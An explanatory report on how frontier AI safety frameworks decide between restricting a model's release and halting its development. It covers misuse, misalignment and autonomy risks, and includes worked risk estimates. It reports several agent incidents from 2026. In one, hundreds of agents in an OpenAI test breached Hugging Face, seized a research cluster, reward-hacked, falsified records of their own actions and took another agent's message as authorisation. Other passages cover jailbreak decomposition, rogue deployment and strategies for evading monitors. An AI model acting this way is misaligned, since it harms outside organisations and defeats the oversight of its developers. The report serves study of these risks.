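# When AI Safety Frameworks Restrict Release and When They Halt Development

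## The stages of a model's life, the kinds of risk, and the two responses

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since September 2023, many of them have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write a safety framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had one by December 2025.

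A framework must also specify what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous and the safeguards are not ready. The company can restrict release, by withholding the model from outside users or giving only a few of them access, or it can halt development. A model withheld from customers may still be running on the company's own computers, and a model in training is already running. How much each response achieves therefore depends on who can run the model at the time and what it can access.

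### From pretraining to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a convenient example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes in detail the steps between training and release. A system card is the report on capabilities and safety tests that a developer issues for a new model.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text (in this case public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts such text well. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. During pretraining, normally only a limited number of employees have them, unless security fails and someone steals them. The model produces text when somebody runs it, but it can access almost nothing because it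 has no tools until somebody connects them.

Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually includes reinforcement learning runs, in which the model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a command line, and earns a reward for success. The same employees control the model, but it can now affect more, because learning software engineering requires it to execute commands on a computer. The effects of those commands outside that computer depend on how well the developer has isolated it. Anthropic automatically screened a significant fraction of the transcripts from these runs and found some reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend. The company could not tell from this how the model would behave in real work.

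Developers test a model during training, using saved copies called checkpoints. The timing of tests can depend on the amount of computation used. Under Anthropic's policy, as METR recorded it in 2025, a fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) called for a comprehensive new assessment. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested a version without safeguards, because a model's refusals may hide what it can do. At this stage, it also gave the model to a few external groups, including government organisations, for tests on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

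Internal deployment is the use of a model for work inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff used to be able to start using a checkpoint as soon as it looked ready on the tests run during training. With Mythos Preview, the company added a 24-hour pause, during which only a small group could run the model and nobody could use it in the internal tools that let a model carry out long tasks by itself. A team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, and in another, security specialists tested whether the model would copy out its weights. Research leadership reviewed the findings and lifted the restrictions, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. The model could then reach whatever employees connected it to, including code and machines with network access.

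Over the following weeks, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took actions that staff had not authorised or had ruled out. The company considered the risk manageable and adjusted the training in response. The 24-hour review had missed the most concerning of these behaviours, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring the model in use. Any proposal to stop internal use therefore has to consider that the incidents happened during internal use and that Anthropic learned of them through it.

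External deployment means making a model available to people outside the company, whether to everyone or to a vetted few. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. A general release would have let a far larger and less familiar group run the model and connect it to systems of their choosing. Publishing the weights would have gone further, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

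### Four kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) groups the risks of advanced AI by the measures that would counter them, rather than by subject matter such as biology or computer security. Most of the paper covers two of these groups, misuse and misalignment.

They define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. Their example is a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with a model's help. The adversary is a person who needs access to the model, and misuse risk is the risk that such a person causes severe harm.

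Misalignment occurs when the AI system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. Shah and colleagues call a harmful output misaligned if its cause is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that therefore lies in the system or its training. They do not mean that the system has conscious knowledge. If a model tells a joke about death to someone who happens to be at a funeral, they would class this as a mistake rather than misalignment, because the model could not have predicted the funeral.

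One of their hypothetical scenarios, which involves no customers, shows what does count. A company trains a system to write software and rewards it based on how many of its changes human reviewers accept and put into service. The system learns to get changes accepted, which is not quite the same as learning to write good code. Once the developers are confident in its work, they give it more permissions and less supervision. It then submits a change with a hidden vulnerability, which later lets it put code into service without any review.

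Shah and colleagues warn that the two groups overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it get its weights out of the company.

Autonomy risk comes from a model that can act at length without human direction. The usual example is autonomous replication, which METR describes as a model's ability to copy itself across servers, manage its own deployment and generate the revenue to keep itself going. Such a model might copy its weights to rented machines and pay the rent by working online. Autonomy is an ability, whereas misalignment concerns what a model does with its abilities, so a model can have either without the other.

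AI research automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. A company might have its current model design, run and interpret the experiments behind its next one. Anthropic watches for the point at which such help compresses two years of progress into one. In April 2026 it concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached that point, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The worry is largely about pace. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body that includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, describes systems that improve themselves so quickly that governance cannot keep up and there is less time to deal with other risks.

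Usage varies between companies. The Frontier Model Forum puts misaligned behaviour and automated AI research under one heading, advanced autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic labels both as "autonomy" threats. A commitment about autonomy may therefore cover much more in one framework than in another.

### Thresholds, restrictions and halts

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in a framework, at which a company must add new safeguards or stop. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it takes the next step.

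A company can still release or keep training a model that has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum separates whether a model has a dangerous ability from whether the risk that remains after adding safeguards is acceptable for deployment or further training. A company halts development or withholds release only if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It may set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. The simplest argument Shah and colleagues describe is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. Much of this depends on judgement. The Forum concedes that risk estimates are more qualitative in AI than in nuclear engineering, where they can be based on the failure rates of components.

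Most safeguards are also much less drastic than a stop. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine protections in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that if one fails, the damage is limited. The two responses that matter most for this report's argument are those left when such protections are not enough.

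Restricting deployment means withholding a model from outside users, or limiting who may use it and for what. For example, Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, though it noted that its safety framework had not required the decision. The restriction applied only to the last stage of the model's life. Employees had already been working with the model for six weeks when the company announced it.

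A development halt means stopping further training of a model. It does not necessarily stop internal use. A company could end a training run and let its staff keep using the latest checkpoint, or it could withdraw the model from staff while training continued. In reinforcement learning, the model trains by attempting tasks, so stopping the run ends that activity, but it does not stop copies already in use elsewhere in the company.

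### An early separation

Governments and researchers distinguished the two responses almost as soon as frameworks existed. The UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The document listed practices for companies to consider but was not binding. It warned that merely developing a high-risk system may do harm if the system "leaks, is stolen or causes harm during internal deployment", and so recommended that developers assess risks before building a model as well as before releasing it.

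It also listed the stages at which a company might need safeguards: continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale public release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as open release. It suggested that at some thresholds, a company might need security measures in place before even its own staff used the model. Companies were to prepare both to pause training runs and to reduce access to models already in use.

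The UK government then distinguished models that may be dangerous merely to possess from models that pose a significant risk only once a company deploys them widely or irreversibly. It worried about possession because a bad actor might obtain the weights. This is a misuse risk that arises before release, so the division between restricting release and halting development did not at first match the division between misuse and misalignment.

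METR's survey lists conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development as separate items among nine elements that recur across the frameworks. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both. Naver, Amazon and xAI had only conditions for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had only conditions for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

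These counts are generous. METR credits Google DeepMind with both conditions based on the same passage, and it credits NVIDIA based on a single sentence about being able to pause development when necessary. The survey describes the policies as of December 2025, and Anthropic replaced its own two months later. Still, the distinction also appears in official texts that METR reproduces alongside the policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable.

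METR says deployment should stop because broad access to a poorly protected model would allow catastrophic misuse. It says development should stop because thieves might take weights that the company cannot yet secure, and because some dangers, such as a model that behaves well under observation while pursuing other aims, "can only be detected and addressed during the training process itself". "Only" may be too strong, since Anthropic's staff discovered the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview in internal use, although the company attributed it to reckless pursuit of assigned tasks rather than hidden aims.

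METR's reasons nevertheless suggest a pattern, in which misuse mostly calls for limits on release and misalignment for earlier action. A frontier developer could apply either response to any dangerous model, so the pattern needs explaining. Shah and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They argue that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself, which developers can assess by examining the model, whereas judging misuse requires considering the setting in which people use it.

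## Why limiting access limits misuse

A developer worried about misuse can usually keep a dangerous model and limit who uses it. Misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm and has access to the model, and the developer controls access as long as the model runs only on the developer's own servers. Restricting access therefore reduces the risk without halting training.

Each step is roughly right but has exceptions. The most important exception is theft of the weights, because a thief can run the model without the company's permission.

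### The malicious person

Misuse by definition involves a malicious person, so this argument doesn't cover every kind of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains the safeguards for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, warns that the model could also cause severe harm through unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. Choosing customers carefully does less to prevent that kind of harm.

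Causing a catastrophe takes capability as well as intent, and companies set their thresholds accordingly. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks of six member companies and found slight variations on the same test. Like Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, the test is whether a model gives non-experts significant help beyond what they could get from other available resources. The Forum adds that information may not be enough, because a non-expert would still need a laboratory and dangerous materials. A cyberattack requires much less equipment, so a model's help probably makes more of a difference there. In both fields, a more capable model increases the share of ill-intentioned people who could succeed.

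### Whether that person needs this particular model

If equally good help is available elsewhere, withholding one model achieves little. The companies' thresholds allow for this, but they use different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021, while Amazon and Meta used what was publicly available at the time of testing. The Forum points out that if the baseline keeps moving, each new model may seem to add little even as absolute capabilities become dangerous.

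OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause makes sense only if one company's restrictions lose some of their value once another company offers the same capability without similar restrictions.

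Restrictions may therefore mostly delay misuse, but the delay can still be valuable. OpenAI argues in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that trusted defenders should have advanced models before attackers use similar ones at scale. Its Daybreak programme gives defenders access to models including GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised research into software flaws. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) that an early search of Firefox found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them, so attackers with an equally capable model will find fewer flaws to exploit. If OpenAI had stopped developing the model instead of restricting it, defenders would not have had this benefit.

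A malicious person can sometimes also exploit a model without having an account. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that somebody else's model may read and follow. Vetting customers does not prevent this because the customer is innocent, so the developer has to make the model itself resistant to such instructions.

### How far the developer controls access

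Users of a hosted model send it requests over the internet but never receive its weights. The company can ask who they are, refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. OpenAI groups these measures by the claim they would support: that malicious users cannot get harmful help from the model, that monitoring would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that the people with access would not misuse it.

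Any of these claims can be wrong. Users may find a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A banned user may open a new account under another name. A vetted organisation may have a careless member. The developer's own employees also have access, however it restricts customers.

Outsiders reportedly got into a restricted Anthropic model partly through a contractor's access. The source is a personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), so the evidence is weak, but this kind of security failure is familiar. Companies can make such failures less likely. For GPT-6 Cyber, Riley reports, OpenAI's API by default accepts requests only from approved networks, which should make a stolen password less useful.

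### A worked example

A simple model shows how these factors combine:

Expected misuse = (users × share who are malicious and able × share of those who get past the safeguards) + misuse through stolen weights

The result is the number of people expected to cause severe harm with the model over a period such as a year. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose 100 million people use a model, and one in 10 million both wants to cause severe harm and could do so with the model's help, which makes ten people. If the safeguards stop 95% of them, the expected number who succeed is 0.5.

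Now suppose the company offers the model to only 1,000 users and removes the safeguards so that they can do legitimate security research. If the same proportion of users are both malicious and able, the expected number of such users is 0.0001. The risk from users falls by a factor of 5,000, even though nothing stops a malicious user who gets access.

Suppose also that theft of the weights adds 0.01 in either case, since the weights are on the company's computers however many customers it has.

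| | General release with safeguards | 1,000 users without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and able users | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Share who get past safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Expected misuse by users | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Expected misuse through theft | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.0101 |

Theft accounts for about 2% of the total under general release, but under restricted access it contributes about a hundred times as much as the users do. Restricting access therefore reduces the total about fiftyfold, rather than the five-thousandfold it would without theft. Removing the last 1,000 users would hardly reduce it further, so at that point the company should put its effort into protecting the weights.

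The conclusion about users does not depend much on the exact figures. Vetting should lower the share of malicious users, but a restricted model might attract the people the company wants to keep out. Even so, one in 2,000 of the restricted group would have to be both malicious and able to cause harm before the group posed as much risk as the general public did with safeguards. That threshold falls as the programme grows, to one in 200,000 with 100,000 users.

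Better safeguards could in principle reduce misuse as much as the restricted programme does without excluding anybody, but they would need to stop 99.999% of malicious users. Stopping 99.9% would reduce misuse by users to the level of the theft term.

The average also doesn't show how likely it is that anyone succeeds. If each of the ten malicious people has an independent 5% chance, the expected number of successes is 0.5, and there is about a 40% chance that at least one person succeeds. If they all share the same jailbreak, which has a 5% chance of working, the expected number is still 0.5, but there is a 95% chance that nobody succeeds and a 5% chance that all ten do. This is one reason to care about how easily a jailbreak spreads. Anthropic rates jailbreaks partly by how many different tasks they work on and how easily an attacker could find them.

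The theft term is the hardest to estimate, and it may vary slightly. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release may attract thieves, while running it on fewer servers may give them fewer opportunities. But the weights stay on the company's computers even when the company limits the number of customers.

### Graded access

Companies can usually release a model with restrictions instead of withholding it entirely. The mildest restriction is to let everyone use the model but block certain requests. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, separate systems that check requests or answers for dangerous content. In the worked example, these measures reduce the share of malicious users who get through.

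When OpenAI tested attempts to jailbreak its models for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who fails can rephrase and try again, so refusals alone may stop a much smaller share of attackers. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers, monitors accounts, and makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

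Anthropic has gone further by offering one model under two names. It began doing this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed in September. According to their joint system card, the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards.

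For cybersecurity, the additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 work in two stages. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A second AI model reviews the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. On most of Anthropic's products, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic found that the safeguards triggered consistently on its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8.

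The underlying model is much more capable. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known flaws in an older version of Firefox, with some of the browser's normal defences missing, and asked it to write working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. The public can use Mythos 5.1 for other work, while the safeguards are meant to stop people from using it to write such attacks.

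The company can also withhold individual features. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, so business customers can benefit from the stronger model without direct access to it.

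Trajectory Labs, one of the external testers that tried to defeat the safeguards on Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests but never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers had some success when they split a task into innocent-looking pieces and hid the overall purpose. In four sessions they got a working attack, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve comparable results on their own.

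These results suggest that the safeguards are hard to defeat, but they do not establish a figure like the 95% in the worked example, because Anthropic hired the testers and determined attackers may have far more than 74 hours. The successful sessions also show a limit of any system that judges requests, since an attacker can make each request harmless on its own and combine the responses elsewhere. Anthropic describes jailbreaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

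Stricter filters make a model less useful to defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic admits that its classifiers stop some legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt tasks that do not appear to involve cybersecurity. A company that vets its users can relax the filters for those it trusts. Anthropic had done this for approved life scientists by September 2026 and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. In October, according to Riley, it rebuilt its cybersecurity programme around three levels of access.

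OpenAI combined several of these measures when it released Astra. On 1 September 2026 it announced that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest capability threshold in its framework, for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The general version could help with defensive work such as reviewing code, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws.

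OpenAI limited Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them through Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of its access programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when the company introduced this tier in August, it gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual system-level cyber safeguards. A second tier, Daybreak Red, offered a specialised model for more advanced work, such as checking whether an exploit works.

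Restrictions on access can be temporary. By 5 November, OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. It also released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had also rated Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers and said the rest would get it within weeks. Riley notes that Google, too, gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model. The worked example suggests that each expansion adds little risk if vetting remains good, but a company that expands its programme quickly may find it harder to check every new user.

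The strictest option is to give no one outside the company access. This prevents all misuse by outside users, but the risk from theft remains.

### Published and stolen weights

All these measures require users to go through the company's servers, so the company can change or withdraw access after release. If it discovers that a group is using a model for cyberattacks, it can close the group's accounts. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, it can update the classifiers for every user at once, and in an emergency it can switch the model off. These steps affect only future requests, so they cannot take back an exploit that a user has already obtained.

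A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor requests or close accounts. Users can also leave out the classifiers that run outside the model. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but users can remove them with further training. If the developer later discovers a danger, it can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one.

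Under OpenAI's framework, if the company intends to publish a model's weights, its tests of dangerous capabilities should include further training of the kind an attacker might do. Publishing the weights of an existing model can also require a new assessment, even if the model was safe enough to offer through the company's servers.

In the worked example, if 100 million people ran a published model and its safeguards stopped no malicious users, the expected number of successful misusers would be 10 instead of 0.5. The developer could not reduce that number afterwards by restricting access.

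Theft has similar consequences on a smaller scale, at least until the thief shares the weights. The thief may also be more skilled and dangerous than a typical user. The additional safeguards that distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1 are not in the weights, so someone who stole the weights would not get those safeguards. The stolen model also could not be relied on to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

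Protecting models from theft takes ordinary but demanding computer security. For models that reach its "High" threshold, the level below Critical, OpenAI requires strict limits on employee access, strong authentication and continuous monitoring for intrusions. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also encrypted Astra's checkpoints and isolated the company's internal systems more strictly.

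Protections against theft have to start earlier than restrictions on customers, because there are weights to steal as soon as training begins. For a model with High biological capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires security controls during development but safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. As METR argues, the risk of theft can even be a reason to halt development.

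## Why misalignment and autonomy risks exist before release

Restricting access reduces misuse because misuse requires a malicious person. Misalignment can cause harm without one, through the model's own actions, whenever somebody runs the model with tools. Companies do this long before release, in reinforcement learning, testing and internal use. Withholding a model from customers does not remove the risk from any of these activities.

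The same applies to autonomy risk, since a model that can replicate itself has that ability before anyone outside the company uses it.

This argument shows where the risk is, but not how large it is. A model may run for years without attempting anything seriously harmful, and if it does, the company may stop it. Estimating the risk requires evidence about how models behave inside companies, much of which dates from 2026.

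### Harm from inside a company

In an essay on the dangers of AI models before public deployment, METR argues that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves may steal the model, and employees may misuse it. A misaligned model might also sabotage further AI research, copy its weights out of the company, or gather human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen even during training. METR therefore criticises safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before release. Such testing suits cars and medicines, where the main danger is to the customer, and it would suit AI too if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

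Sabotaged research is the clearest example of a risk that exists before release. Companies increasingly use agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own. An agent that writes code to train or test the next model could weaken a safety test or insert a hidden flaw, much like the coding system in Shah and colleagues' scenario. Restricting release does almost nothing to prevent this, because customers' agents do not normally work on the developer's next model.

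A model is also more likely to get its weights out of the company when employees use it than when customers do. When a customer uses a hosted model, the copy that answers normally has no access to the files that contain its weights. An agent working for an employee may be on the same network as those files. According to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights. An agent using one employee's permissions would therefore also have to deceive a second person. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026.

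The argument applies less well to a model's influence over people. A model can persuade people through conversation alone, and a company has far fewer employees than a popular product has users, so keeping the model from the public limits this danger. But employees can give a model more permissions or weaken its safeguards, so persuading a few of them might do more damage than persuading many customers.

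METR also points out that the risks from internal use end when the use ends, whereas thieves can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. A misaligned model does nothing while it is in storage, so its danger depends on how much the company runs it, what it can access, and how well the company monitors it.

### A worked example

These factors can be combined in the same way as those for misuse:

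Expected serious incidents = hours of running × serious attempts per hour × share of attempts the company fails to stop

Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If that many agents ran continuously for a 30-day month, they would accumulate 21.6 million agent-hours. Suppose, using an invented rate, that an agent makes one serious attempt to cause harm in every 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years of continuous work. The company would then face about two attempts a month, even with no outside users. If the attempts were independent, there would be an 88% chance of at least one in any given month.

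If the company stopped 95% of the attempts, one would succeed about every nine months. Making the model safer would also help, but to keep the chance of any attempt in a year below 10%, agents would have to make no more than about one attempt in 2.5 billion hours. A company could hardly confirm this before internal use began, because 30,000 agents would need more than nine years to run for that many hours in total.

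This calculation does not include the number of customers. Limiting the model to 1,000 users, which removed nearly all misuse by users in the earlier example, would not reduce the two internal attempts a month. It would prevent only the additional attempts that customers' agents might make.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. A situation that leads one agent to misbehave may lead hundreds to do so at once, so an average of two attempts a month could mean a long quiet period followed by one very large incident. OpenAI had an incident of this kind in July 2026.

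### Incidents inside companies in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. The agents were running inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, which used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it applies for customers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Most of the agents that caused the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

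Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They set up an unauthorised message board, got onto the internet, and eventually broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

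METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

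The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but after reading a public paper about ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the strings properly. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's participation figures are better supported than its account of motives. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though Sol was one of the models involved. Sol made mistakes, and METR suspects that its descriptions of the agents' behaviour were sometimes too charitable. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

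According to OpenAI, those earlier events began in May. In the training runs, agents without the necessary files or internet access tried to get them anyway. One left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. Over a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them. Unauthorised messages did not become much more common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

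The incident supports each step of the argument. The model ran with tools in training and tests, did things that OpenAI did not want, and harmed another company. Deciding not to release the research model could not have prevented the harm, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

Anthropic was also affected. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. The significant incidents with Mythos Preview, by contrast, had happened during ordinary internal work. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run.

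METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This count suggests that the problem is widespread, but it does not provide the rate the worked example needs, because nobody has published how many hours agents ran without incident.

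### What the agents were able to do

The July breach shows that current agents can find unknown flaws in software, combine them into an attack and get into well-defended systems without human direction. The agents also achieved more together than they could have alone. METR found that they divided up the work, built tools for one another and sometimes risked their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the others.

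The agents were much less capable in other ways. They interfered with each other's work and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI mentions no attempt by the agents to copy out their own weights.

Earlier in the year, METR had studied these abilities more systematically to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR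 expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

80,000 Hours describes one gap at Anthropic that might have let an agent obtain enough computing power for a minimal rogue deployment, running roughly one copy of a frontier model. Expanding it would require good judgement over a long period, which the models lacked. METR researcher David Rein collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring. When he asked Anthropic's best internal models to tell them apart, they did little better than guessing.

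Autonomous replication would also require a model to earn money. In one trial, testers gave Claude Opus 4.7 four days, internet access and $5,000, and told it to make as much money as it could. It made no money in four attempts. Four runs of a model that Anthropic has since replaced are weak evidence about newer models, but they suggest that hacking skill can develop well before the other abilities a model would need to survive outside a company.

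The July incident is mostly consistent with METR's conclusions. The agents were active for weeks, but OpenAI was not looking for them for most of that time. Once an alert on 19 July led to a proper investigation, OpenAI took less than a week to shut down nearly all work with the family of models responsible. OpenAI had also started the agents itself and knew they were running, though not what they were doing, so they were not a rogue deployment in the usual sense.

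Still, the attack involved 700 cooperating agents, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a single agent making a small and clumsy start. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### What they were inclined to do

An agent that can break into another company's systems may have no tendency to do so. The incidents give some evidence about this tendency, which researchers call propensity, but that evidence is much harder to interpret than the evidence about ability.

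None of the incidents shows that a model had a settled hostile aim. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously. In its earlier assessment, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, but it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished.

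The evidence on concealment supports the same conclusion. At least a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face transcripts were interested in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some of it in small trials. In the cases that METR examined, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than escaping human oversight. The agents made little effort to hide this reasoning, and they often stated openly in it what they were trying to do.

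Difficult tasks seem to cause much of the bad behaviour. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one very hard programming task in METR's tests, although companies report much lower rates in general use. The single rate per hour in the worked example therefore hides how much the risk varies with the task. The same model may be close to harmless on an easy task but quite likely to cheat on an impossible one.

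This is partly reassuring, because a company can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for admitting that they cannot complete a task. But OpenAI admits that in training runs of this size, it struggles to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. Employees will also sometimes ask agents to do things that cannot be done.

The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real company's systems, then treated another agent's message telling it to go ahead as authorisation. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

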